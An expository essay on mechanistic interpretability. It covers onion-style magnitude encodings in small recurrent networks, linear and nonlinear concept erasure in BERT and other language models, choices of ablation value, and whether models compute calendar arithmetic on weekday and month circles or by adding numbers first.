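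The steps between scales don't have to be this large. If each token is γ times the size of the one before, all the later tokens add up to less than γ/(1 − γ) times the current one, which is below 1 whenever γ is below 0.5. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified model with γ = 0.4, where the later tokens total at most two thirds of the current one, and all five copies learned the task perfectly. The ninth token is only about 0.0007 times the size of the first, so numerical precision limits how long a list can be, although the trained GRUs managed nine tokens with 16-bit numbers.

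Suppose a researcher wants to change only the second token of B A C, using C C B as the source. The result should be B C C. The source's hidden state is (0, 0.01, 1.1), because C appears at the first two scales. Turning an A into a C involves the plane that contains the vectors for A and C, so the researcher might copy the first and third entries across. That gives (0, 1, 1.1), which the network decodes as C B B, so the patch has changed all three tokens.

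No other fixed subspace would do better. Let P be the projection onto any subspace, and let p₁, p₂, p₃ and q₁, q₂, q₃ be the token vectors of the base and source lists. The patch adds

P(q₁ − p₁) + 0.1 P(q₂ − p₂) + 0.01 P(q₃ − p₃)

To copy the second token exactly for every choice of tokens, P must leave the difference between any two token vectors unchanged. Then it also leaves q₁ − p₁ and q₃ − p₃ unchanged, so it copies the first and third tokens too.

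Relabelling the features makes this encoding linear. Each token gets a decimal whose digits mark where it occurs, so the entry for C is 0.01 in B A C and 0.11 in B C C. This number depends only on the list, and the network stores it along a single direction. The relabelling doesn't solve the original problem, because the task needs one position at a time and extracting a digit from a decimal is not a linear operation. Onion features meet Olah's requirement for addition but not the one for scaling, since shrinking a token's vector to a tenth of its length moves the token to a later position instead of representing it more weakly.

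### An edit with a stated mechanism

The onion edit replaces the token at position j by adding a scaled difference between two token vectors:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where s_j = gγʲ + βj + b

Training sets the token vectors e and the four scaling parameters g, γ, β and b, each with one entry per number in the hidden state. In the three-token example, the edit from A to C at position 2 adds 0.1(C − A) to the state, giving (0, 1, 0.11), which decodes correctly as B C C.

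At size 64, this edit succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 1% for pair subspaces. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, so that the scale couldn't decay from one position to the next, it succeeded only 21% of the time. Extra flexibility doesn't explain the gap between the onion edit and DAS, since at this size the edit has 34 × 64 = 2,176 learned numbers and a rotation of 64 dimensions has 2,016 degrees of freedom before DAS assigns any coordinates.

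The form of the edit also restricts what it can fit. Each token has one vector for all nine positions, and each position has one set of scales for all 30 tokens. The change depends only on the old token, the new token and the position, so the edit can't adapt to the rest of the list. A free-form nonlinear map can respond to the entire activation, so it may compute the variable itself instead of finding it.

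A 2025 competition on locating variables in language models shows why this is a practical problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that DAS averaged 75% when swapping which continent Llama 3.1 8B assigned to a city. Adding a small neural network to DAS during training raised this to 83%, but adding only a simple squashing function raised it to 84%. The paper warns that expressive maps can find features that are not in the model, and calls for more controls. *Parasite Features* (2026) found spurious variables even with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

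The onion edit's success does not prove that a network uses the onion encoding. The edit also works at sizes 512 and 1,024, where linear subspaces explain the behaviour about as well or better. It even reaches 92% to 98% on networks without feedback at sizes 256 and above, although those networks store each position in its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate sharply closing gates by combining many decay rates, one for each number in the hidden state. The edit better distinguishes networks with and without feedback when they are small. At size 64, it scored 41% without feedback, less than half its score with feedback.

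The edit also uses separately learned token vectors instead of activations copied from a source run, so it is closer to steering than to patching.

The case for onions in the small networks therefore depends on other evidence. The linear searches fail, the gates fade together, and probes fail unless they peel, subtracting each token before reading the next. At size 64, a peeling probe recovered 97% of lists, while probes that tried to read the whole list at once recovered 1% if they were linear and 4% if they had a hidden layer. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, a probe with a hidden layer easily recovered the black and white discs that a linear probe could not.

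### Why only the small networks?

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion encoding to a lack of space. Giving each of thirty tokens a separate direction for each of nine positions would require 270 distinguishable directions, but a small network has only 48 or 64 dimensions. An onion needs just 30 directions, which it reuses at different magnitudes.

A control in the same paper complicates this account. The networks of size 64 without feedback repeated every test list correctly, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the lists from their hidden states, so 64 dimensions are enough for a mostly linear encoding. A GRU can't peel an onion without feedback. A small hidden state may still encourage onion encodings, but only in networks that have feedback.

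This matters for larger models because Csordás and colleagues suspect that language models are also short of representational space. But the capacity bounds from Garg and colleagues weaken that argument.

Transformers also have less need for onion representations, because attention can read the residual stream of any earlier token and a whole list doesn't have to fit in one vector. Onions suit lists that a network reads back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that onions can't serve as general storage from which a network can fetch any item.

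*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes a stronger argument from the transformer's design. Attention heads and the final output step read the residual stream through linear maps, and the paper proves that any feature decoded exactly through such a map must lie in a fixed linear subspace. To test this, Saurez, Lee and Har gave a small transformer a nonlinear output step and trained it on division in modular arithmetic. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe reached about 20%. In some other runs, the transformer arranged numbers in a circle anyway, and the linear probe succeeded.

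The experiment shows that a linear output step can discourage other encodings. But the theorem assumes linear decoding, so it doesn't cover a variable that the network decodes in some other way. The GRUs also have a linear output step, which scores every token, and the network outputs the highest-scoring one. This is enough to find the outermost layer of an onion, even though no linear map recovers the whole list.

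Small transformers can use magnitude to store order. *Order by Scale* describes a transformer with attention but no feed-forward layers that represents an ordered pair as a weighted sum, whose relative weights encode the order. In a follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* found one sparse-autoencoder feature whose strength tracked how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. Rescaling this feature swapped the order in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the feature was active. An analysis that recorded only whether the feature was on or off would have missed this relationship. Both results come from a toy model, and *Order by Scale* leaves looking for such encodings in large language models to future work.

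### Pretrained language models

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a philosophical account of what it takes to implement a computation, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote that they knew of no causal variable realised nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. Work from 2026 has not clearly changed that. Lee and colleagues' survey lists onion encodings only for GRUs, and most of its counterexamples in pretrained language models are circles and spirals.

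If a curve such as a circle or spiral has a linear subspace to itself, a linear method can swap it without changing variables stored outside that subspace. Examples include the weekday circle and the curved position counts described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The variables in an onion share all their directions, so there is no separate subspace to find.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested whether a transformer's attention heads encode position in the length of the vectors they write. Length should then track position closely, but the correlation was at most 0.31 in absolute value. Position instead followed a smooth curve in a fixed two-dimensional subspace. Removing that subspace from the heads' outputs raised the model's prediction error 38 times as much as control ablations did, so the model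 uses this signal, which is curved but can still be isolated by a linear subspace.

Two other results suggest that models use nonlinear variables, but do not establish it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 model-task combinations and found five in which only a nonlinear probe could decode the answer. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in nonlinear form. One of the decoders that failed could also only rescale and shift each coordinate, which is much more restrictive than a full linear probe. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, reports a nonlinear feature that affects behaviour in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but found it with a free-form invertible network rather than from a stated mechanism like the GRUs' fading gates.

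## Erasing grammatical information: what linear ablation leaves behind

Language models need grammatical information to predict words well. After "The boy that holds the keys", the next verb should be singular, such as "goes", to agree with "boy" and not with the nearer noun "keys". To find out whether a model uses a piece of grammatical information, researchers can ablate it, a technique called concept erasure. Most erasure methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, so an encoding like those in the small recurrent networks could survive them.

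### Erasing one direction after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe for the concept and deletes the probe's direction from every activation. It repeats both steps on the resulting activations until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied INLP to BERT, a model that predicts hidden (masked) words from the words on both sides, and added two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, to measure the harm from simply losing dimensions. The second restores the erased labels as extra inputs and retrains the output step. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the drop.

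Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT's last layer meant removing 264 of its 768 dimensions. The model's accuracy at predicting words it could see in the input fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after random deletion. Giving the part-of-speech labels back to the model raised accuracy to 97.3%. A probe could also identify where phrases start with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing that information did not reduce the model's word-prediction accuracy.

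Elazar and colleagues also count the grammatical relations between words among the properties that matter. The evidence for this is much weaker, because INLP had to delete 738 dimensions to erase them. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting random dimensions also reduced it to 12.3%, and returning the labels raised it to only 73.8%.

### Removing number from the noun or the verb

Subject-verb agreement is a cleaner test, since a model can't reliably choose between "goes" and "go" without knowing whether the subject is singular or plural. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, 2022) gave BERT Wikipedia sentences with the verb masked and counted how often it gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. They used INLP to erase grammatical number at one layer and one position, either the subject noun or the masked verb. The table shows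 the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Deleting equally many random directions at these layers lowered performance by at most 1 point. Deleting the noun's number directions from the verb, or the verb's from the noun, also had little effect. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation, and BERT seems to encode number differently for nouns and verbs.

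The results at layer 8 show that a null result from erasing number at one word doesn't rule out that BERT uses number. Erasing it at the verb lowered a probe's accuracy there by 42 points but had no effect on agreement, and erasing it at the noun lowered agreement accuracy by only 4 points. BERT still chose the right verb, so the information must also have been somewhere else. Further tests suggested that it was in the other words in the sentence. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb from attending to the noun, agreement accuracy fell by about 10 points, but when they stopped every word from attending to the noun, it fell by up to 40.

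### Replacing the information with its opposite

A more demanding test gives the model false information and checks whether it makes the mistake that information predicts. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called AlterRep. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "skater" because it is outside the relative clause "that the officers love". If BERT processed the verb as though it were inside the clause, it should become more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

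They first used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the training sentences were in the past tense, so that verbs did not reveal number, and the same words appeared inside a clause in some sentences and outside one in others. Let h_N be the part of the activation that none of the eight directions w covers. The two altered activations are

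h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w · h| w

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w · h| w

All eight probes classify h⁺ as inside a relative clause and h⁻ as outside one, regardless of the original activation. With α = 1, the edit flips the sign of each component that points the wrong way. The main experiments used α = 4, which exaggerates the change.

Ravfogel and colleagues edited the masked verb at one layer at a time, in 1,750 sentences of each type. They measured error as the wrong form's share of the total probability given to "is" and "are". In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, the error was 8% before the edit. Moving the verb "inside" the clause at layer 7 raised the error by 14 points. Moving it "outside" lowered the error by at most 2 points, which was within the error bars, but there was little room to improve. Among sentences that BERT got wrong before the edit, the error fell by as much as 16 points.

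The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Edits in ten random subspaces caused only small changes, which did not follow the predicted pattern. These results are better evidence than a loss of accuracy alone, because we would not expect general damage to produce this particular mistake and spare the control sentences. With a larger edit (α = 8), the control sentences began to go wrong too, perhaps because the activations were too far from natural ones.

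Probes detected the clause boundary with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial word embeddings, but only edits to layers 5 to 8 had the predicted effect. Ravfogel and colleagues don't conclude that the other layers' boundary information goes unused. Because BERT's layers are nonlinear, they take a positive result as evidence of a causal role but are more cautious about a negative one.

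### The smallest linear edit

INLP often deletes far more than necessary. In a part-of-speech experiment on BERT, *LEACE* (2023) reports that twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the concept partly readable, while LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) deleted 17. Erasure did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method also changed the conclusion about which layer mattered most.

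LEACE relies on the fact that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This holds for any convex loss function, such as the cross-entropy used to train most probes.

If all classes have the same mean activation, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess. The classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean, and with a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at their average. The classifier therefore does no better than if every activation were replaced by its class mean. When the means are equal, those replacements are identical, which leaves only a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, a small weight along the difference always lowers the cross-entropy.

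To make the means equal, LEACE computes

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all affine edits (linear maps plus a constant) that make the class means equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes one direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that deleting a steering vector is a special case of LEACE when the activations have zero mean and uncorrelated components of equal variance, so the simple ablation formula has the same limitation.

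LEACE can leave a feature fully intact when the feature is encoded by an exclusive-or relation, like the one that hid disc colour from linear probes in Othello-GPT. Suppose a and b are each 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the network stores a on one axis and b on another. Let c = ab. Then c is 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so P is zero and LEACE returns every activation unchanged, even though multiplying the two coordinates gives c exactly.

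The guarantee does not cover accuracy either. A classifier that predicts c = 1 whenever a + b is greater than 1 is right on three of the four points, while a constant guess is right on two. Its cross-entropy is still no better than the constant guess's. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a member of one class above a member of the other. A linear score can still be useful by that measure when the means are equal.

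### Stored or only computable?

This layer may not have encoded c in the first place, since a flexible probe may be computing it. If a property counted as encoded whenever a probe could compute it, almost every property of a sentence would count as encoded wherever the activations still identify the sentence.

How later layers use a and b is more informative. A researcher could flip a alone, then b alone, then both. If the output depends on c, flipping either one alone should change the output, and flipping both should not. If the network uses a and b for separate purposes, flipping both should produce the changes seen in each single flip.

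Even if the output depends on c, no edit to this layer can change c while leaving both a and b alone. So it is more accurate to say that the layer stores a and b, and that a later layer computes c from them. If that later layer writes c along its own direction, linear erasure can remove it there. This is a good reason to erase at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. Each layer's eraser is fitted after the earlier ones have been applied.

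Erasing c from the original layer also removes information about a or b. The pair (a, b) carries two bits, and any edited version that contains no information about c can keep at most one. For example, the eraser could keep a and delete b. If the model then fails at some task, it may have needed b and never used c.

### Attempts at nonlinear erasure

One way to remove nonlinear information is to add nonlinear coordinates and then apply linear erasure in the larger space. Adding ab as a third coordinate makes c linear in the new coordinates. Kernel methods do this implicitly, using a similarity function that acts like a dot product in a larger space. However, it is hard to convert the edited result back to an ordinary activation. For example, setting the third coordinate to zero turns (1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 0), which no pair (a, b) can produce.

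In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to approximate this last step and tested the method on gender in GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel and settings averaged 59%, but other classifiers could still recover gender. A polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel was used for erasure.

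*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open.

Results have improved since then. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear dependence gradually and track how much useful information is lost. They find that more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better, lose less.

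*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) instead trains an encoder to produce a code independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's label. On BERT representations of short biographies, neural-network probes recovered gender only about 56% of the time, which is roughly chance. Profession could still be predicted with 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator at the same level of gender erasure. On a LLaMA model, probes still recovered gender about 63% of the time.

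Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete and preserves everything else if reconstruction is perfect, the code is fully independent of the concept, and the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. Real concepts often fail the last condition. In the paper's toxicity data, a prompt's topic alone predicts with 71.4% accuracy whether the prompt is toxic, against 50% by chance, so no method can hide toxicity completely and keep the topic intact.

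For interpretability, the model also has to keep working when a researcher puts the edited activation back into it. In Qwen2.5 7B, replacing the final activations with the decoder's converted versions raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding the activations without changing the toxicity label did similar damage, so the problem was the reconstruction. Without that control, a researcher could have mistaken the rise in perplexity for evidence that the model depends on toxicity information.

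In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) keep the edited vector in the original space and move it only along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. They report better erasure with less harm to other concepts in 119 settings across text and images. They measure both with probes, so the experiments show what a classifier can recover after erasure, but not whether the model had been using the erased information.

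### What to put in its place

Every ablation replaces the removed information with some value, and the choice of value can greatly change the result. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the average, and resampled ablation uses the value from another input chosen at random. Optimal ablation uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

Suppose a component outputs 2 for a singular subject and 12 for a plural one, and 70% of subjects are singular. Later layers choose "are" if the output is above 4 and "is" if it is between 1 and 4. If it is below 1, they produce neither verb.

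| Ablation | Value inserted | Wrong verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% |
| Mean | 5 | 70% |
| Resampled | 2 or 12, at random | 42% |
| Optimal | any constant from 1 to 4 | 30% |

All four ablations remove the same information. Without the subject's number, a model could always answer "is" and be wrong 30% of the time, so any error above 30% comes from the inserted value. The later layers don't function when the component is set to zero, and the mean falls on the plural side of the threshold. Resampling uses only natural values for the component, but it gives the model false information rather than none, and the value may be inconsistent with the rest of the activation. Optimal ablation does the least harm, but a researcher has to search for the constant, and the best one depends on the data and the measure of performance.

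LEACE behaves like mean ablation because it subtracts only the deviation from the mean μ. *LEACE* compares the method with SAL, an earlier linear eraser that does not correct for the mean and ignores correlations between features. Erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Since both methods remove the linear information, the paper attributes SAL's extra loss to damage to other information.

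Some of LEACE's effect may also be damage. A predictor that uses only token frequencies scores 2.66 on the text used for the Pythia models. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse, including Pythia 6.9B at 3.57. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to match token frequencies. The random control did not reveal this problem, probably because a few random directions in a large space carry little information the model needs.

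### When later layers make up the loss

A network can recover from an ablation later in the same run, which researchers call self-repair. Later layers may copy the missing information from another position, rebuild it from traces the ablation left behind, or rely on components that normally contribute little.

Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers. With the words visible in the input, probes on later layers came within 5.7 to 12.7 points of their usual accuracy. The erasure covered all the ordinary tokens, so later layers are unlikely to have copied the information from another word. The remaining dimensions probably still identified each word, and later layers recomputed its part of speech. When the word was masked, later layers recovered much less after erasure at layer 2, and probes on them reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy. Simai and colleagues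 edited only the last layer of Qwen because attention to unedited positions partly undoes edits made at earlier layers.

A model may still use a concept even if its behaviour doesn't change after linear ablation, because it may use a nonlinear encoding or another copy of the concept, or reconstruct it later. Researchers can make a null result more convincing by erasing the concept at all layers and positions, and by checking with nonlinear probes that the information does not return. They can also show that the same procedure changes behaviour when it erases a concept the model is known to rely on.

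A loss of behaviour after erasure doesn't prove that the model was using the erased concept, because the eraser may also damage unrelated computations or remove information that is merely correlated with the concept. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, the difference between the average activations for women and men will include some of the difference between nurses and other professions. Deleting that difference also removes some information about profession, and a random-direction control won't detect the problem. Giving the erased gender labels back to the model helps, because a model that was using only gender should recover. Predicting a specific error in advance also helps, as AlterRep did with "are" in place of "is".

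## The weekday circle: whether the model computes with the shape it contains

Unlike an onion, a circle lies in a plane, so a patch can swap the part of the activation in that plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of weekdays and months in several language models, and changed two models' answers to calendar questions by moving activations around the circles. They concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in those tasks. Later work found that Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions by adding ordinary numbers and then converting the total into a day or a month. The original patches would succeed whether a model computed with the circle or added ordinary numbers, so they could not show which procedure it used.

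### What makes a feature two-dimensional

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so finding a plane does not show that a feature is two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that are either separable or a mixture. Separable parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as might be true of the latitude and longitude of places. In a mixture, only one part is active at a time, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

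Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the paper uses two scores:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

Mutual information measures how much knowing one part of a feature, a, tells you about the other, b. The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. On a circle, mutual information stays high at every rotation, because the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that a narrow band can cover, with the band's width set by ε. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

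Seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon would score well, because a thin band can cover at most two of them, or 29%. The strict definition, read literally, would still count them as a mixture, since a line can pass through two corners and miss the other five. Whether the weekdays are irreducible is therefore a matter of degree, especially if *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) is right that they are seven discrete states and not a continuous ring.

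These definitions describe where activations fall, not what a model does with them, which Engels and colleagues list as a limitation. They considered a definition based on interventions but preferred one that did not require choosing prompts in advance.

The weekday circle is linear in one sense, because it lies in a plane. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, which started a discussion about whether "multidimensional" and "nonlinear" mean the same thing. The final version describes these features as linear in that a low-dimensional flat subspace contains them, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

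### Finding circles without looking for them

A group of sparse-autoencoder directions can indicate a curve. Two directions can span a circle's plane, but then both would be active at almost every point, and the autoencoder's training penalises active directions. A large autoencoder does better by spacing many directions around the circle and using only a few at a time. Neighbouring directions then have high cosine similarity, so they are easy to group.

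Engels and colleagues grouped about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's directions alone and plotted the result. Three clusters showed days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. They picked these out by eye, but the clusters also ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 by the two scores. Using the same approach, they found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B, with "winter" falling between December and January. They inspected about 2,000 Mistral clusters and found no other clear cases.

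In GPT-2, the circles were closer to cones, because their radius varied along another direction that represented intensity. This fits Olah's picture of rays from the origin.

GPT-2 also shows why we shouldn't infer a computation from a shape. It has both circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 10 of 144 month questions, such as "Four months from January is". Guessing would give about the same results. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and the paper proves that this symmetry produces circles in word-embedding models. A model can therefore acquire a month circle by learning which words occur together, without using it for arithmetic.

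### Moving Monday around the circle

Two larger models could do the tasks. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143, respectively. Engels and colleagues intervened on the token that names the starting day or month.

They first trained a linear probe Q to read two circle coordinates from the activation's five leading principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most). If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day d belongs at

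circle(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

The patch then sets the activation to

h′ = h̄ + Q⁺(circle(d) − Qh̄)

where h̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and Q⁺ converts circle coordinates back into an activation. The result has the new day's position on the circle and average values everywhere else. Nothing comes from a source run except the name of the day. The averaging removes any other trace of the original day, which the model might otherwise use as a backup.

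In early layers, this patch changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually did better than swapping all five principal components, but that comparison favours the circle because the five-component patch left the rest of the original activation in place.

At layer 8 of Mistral, the average weekday patch put the new answer 2.58 logits above the original one (a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities). The lead was 2.01 with the plane from the sparse autoencoder, but that plane carried over better to other layers. At layer 6 it gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect there. This is good evidence that the plane is more than a product of fitting a probe to the test prompts.

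Engels and colleagues also moved the activation over a grid of angles and radii, including points well inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which suggests that the angle encodes the day.

These results show that the plane carries the starting day and that later layers use what a researcher puts there, but not how the model adds two days to Monday. A model would pass the test whether it rotated Monday's point by two sevenths of a turn or used the point to look up a number for Monday and then did ordinary addition.

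The paper's evidence about the addition itself is weaker. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, the leading principal components showed no obvious circle for the answer. One appeared at layer 25 of Mistral only after the researchers subtracted the parts of the activations they could predict from the starting day alone or the number of days alone. They suggested the model might be using a trigonometric method like the one earlier researchers found in small transformers trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps around like a clock).

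### Numbers on several circles at once

Ordinary numbers have circles too. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a linear map applied to the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Plotting the number a along a line and one cosine-sine pair around a circle gives a helix, so the full structure is called a generalised helix. The position on the circle with period T shows the remainder when a is divided by T. With T = 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point, so the angle gives the last digit. With T = 2, all even numbers share one point and all odd numbers share another.

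To test the helix, they fitted it to the activations and patched the fitted version into prompts with a different first number. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility as a fit does not explain the result. But the helix did worse than principal components on three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5, so it may not be the only way these models represent numbers.

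Adding on a circle means adding angles. For angles A and B, the cosine of the total is

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a similar formula gives the sine. This is the "Clock" algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark found components of GPT-J that read the helices for a and b and write one for a + b, but they could not isolate the multiplication. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

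A calendar question could therefore involve both a month circle, with period 12, and number circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

### One question, two procedures

A model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotation or by addition. If January is at 30° on the month circle, February at 60° and so on, then August is at 240°. Rotating six months, or 180°, from August gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, so the answer is February. Adding gives 8 + 6 = 14, and the model then has to learn or compute that 14 means February.

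If a researcher replaces August with March at the month token, as Engels and colleagues did, rotation gives 90° + 180° = 270° and addition gives 3 + 6 = 9, both of which are September. The two procedures agree for every month and offset because both are correct ways to answer the question.

The procedures differ in their intermediate results. "One month after January" is also February, so rotation gives 60° for both questions, and they can't be distinguished on the month circle. Addition gives 2 for this question and 14 for the other. A researcher can expose this difference by patching the intermediate result into a run on a plain sum, such as "3+5=", where the later layers output a number instead of a month.

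| Intervention | Prediction if the model rotates | Prediction if the model adds first |
|---|---|---|
| Replace August with March in "six months after August" | September | September |
| Patch the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum | the same output as the row below | 14 |
| Patch the result of "one month after January" into a plain sum | the same output as the row above | 2 |

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock.

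### Where the inputs meet

To choose which intermediate result to patch, they had to find where the model combines its inputs. They trained DAS separately for the starting month, the offset and the answer, always at the last token. Swapping worked best just before the layer 18 MLP (that layer's feed-forward block) for the starting month and offset, and just after it for the answer. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy on held-out pairs, in percent.

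| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

After the MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, as expected if the model has already merged the month into a result.

Whole-state patching, which makes no assumption about the shape of a feature, supports the same order. At layer 15, Feucht and colleagues copied the entire last-token activation from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". In 81% of such patches, the model combined the copied offset with the original day, which here gives Saturday. The offset therefore reaches the last token before the day does. The day seems to arrive by about layer 18, because patching the day's own token stops working around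 there.

These results don't establish which procedure the model uses. The DAS subspaces have 8 to 16 dimensions, enough to hold either a month circle or several number circles.

They then used a probe to look for the circle itself. At the token that names the starting month, the probe found a circle at every layer, as Engels and colleagues would predict. At the last token, it reliably found the answer's circle only in layers 22 to 25, although the answer could be patched from layer 18 onward. This suggests that the model uses the month circle to represent its answer rather than to compute it. But the probe searched only the five leading principal components, and in Mistral, Engels and colleagues found the answer's circle in the leading components only after removing other signals. The probe could have missed a faint month circle at layer 18 for the same reason.

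### Patching months into sums

Patching between tasks does not depend on whether a circle is found. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces for months and plain addition, then copied the part of the activation in that combined subspace from a month question into an addition question. At layer 18, the model output the total implied by the month question, such as 14 (8 + 6) for six months after August, in more than 60% of cases. Month questions with the same answer but different totals produced different numbers, which could not happen if the result were stored only on a month circle. The patch never made the model more likely to output a month.

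The patch also worked on questions that the model gets wrong. For example, October is month 10, so adding twenty months gives a total of 30, which corresponds to June. For wrongly answered questions of this kind, the patch brought out the correct total 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

In the other direction, copying the result of "6+8=" into any month question should give February. Such patches succeeded at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks, and on months about as often as the unpatched model answers correctly.

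The patch may carry the two inputs instead of their total, leaving the model's later layers to add them when it runs the plain sum. This is unlikely for months, because accuracy for the inputs collapses after the layer 18 MLP. It is more plausible for hours, where patching into a sum was already quite effective at layer 16. Hours are written as numerals, so their inputs may already be in a form that addition can use.

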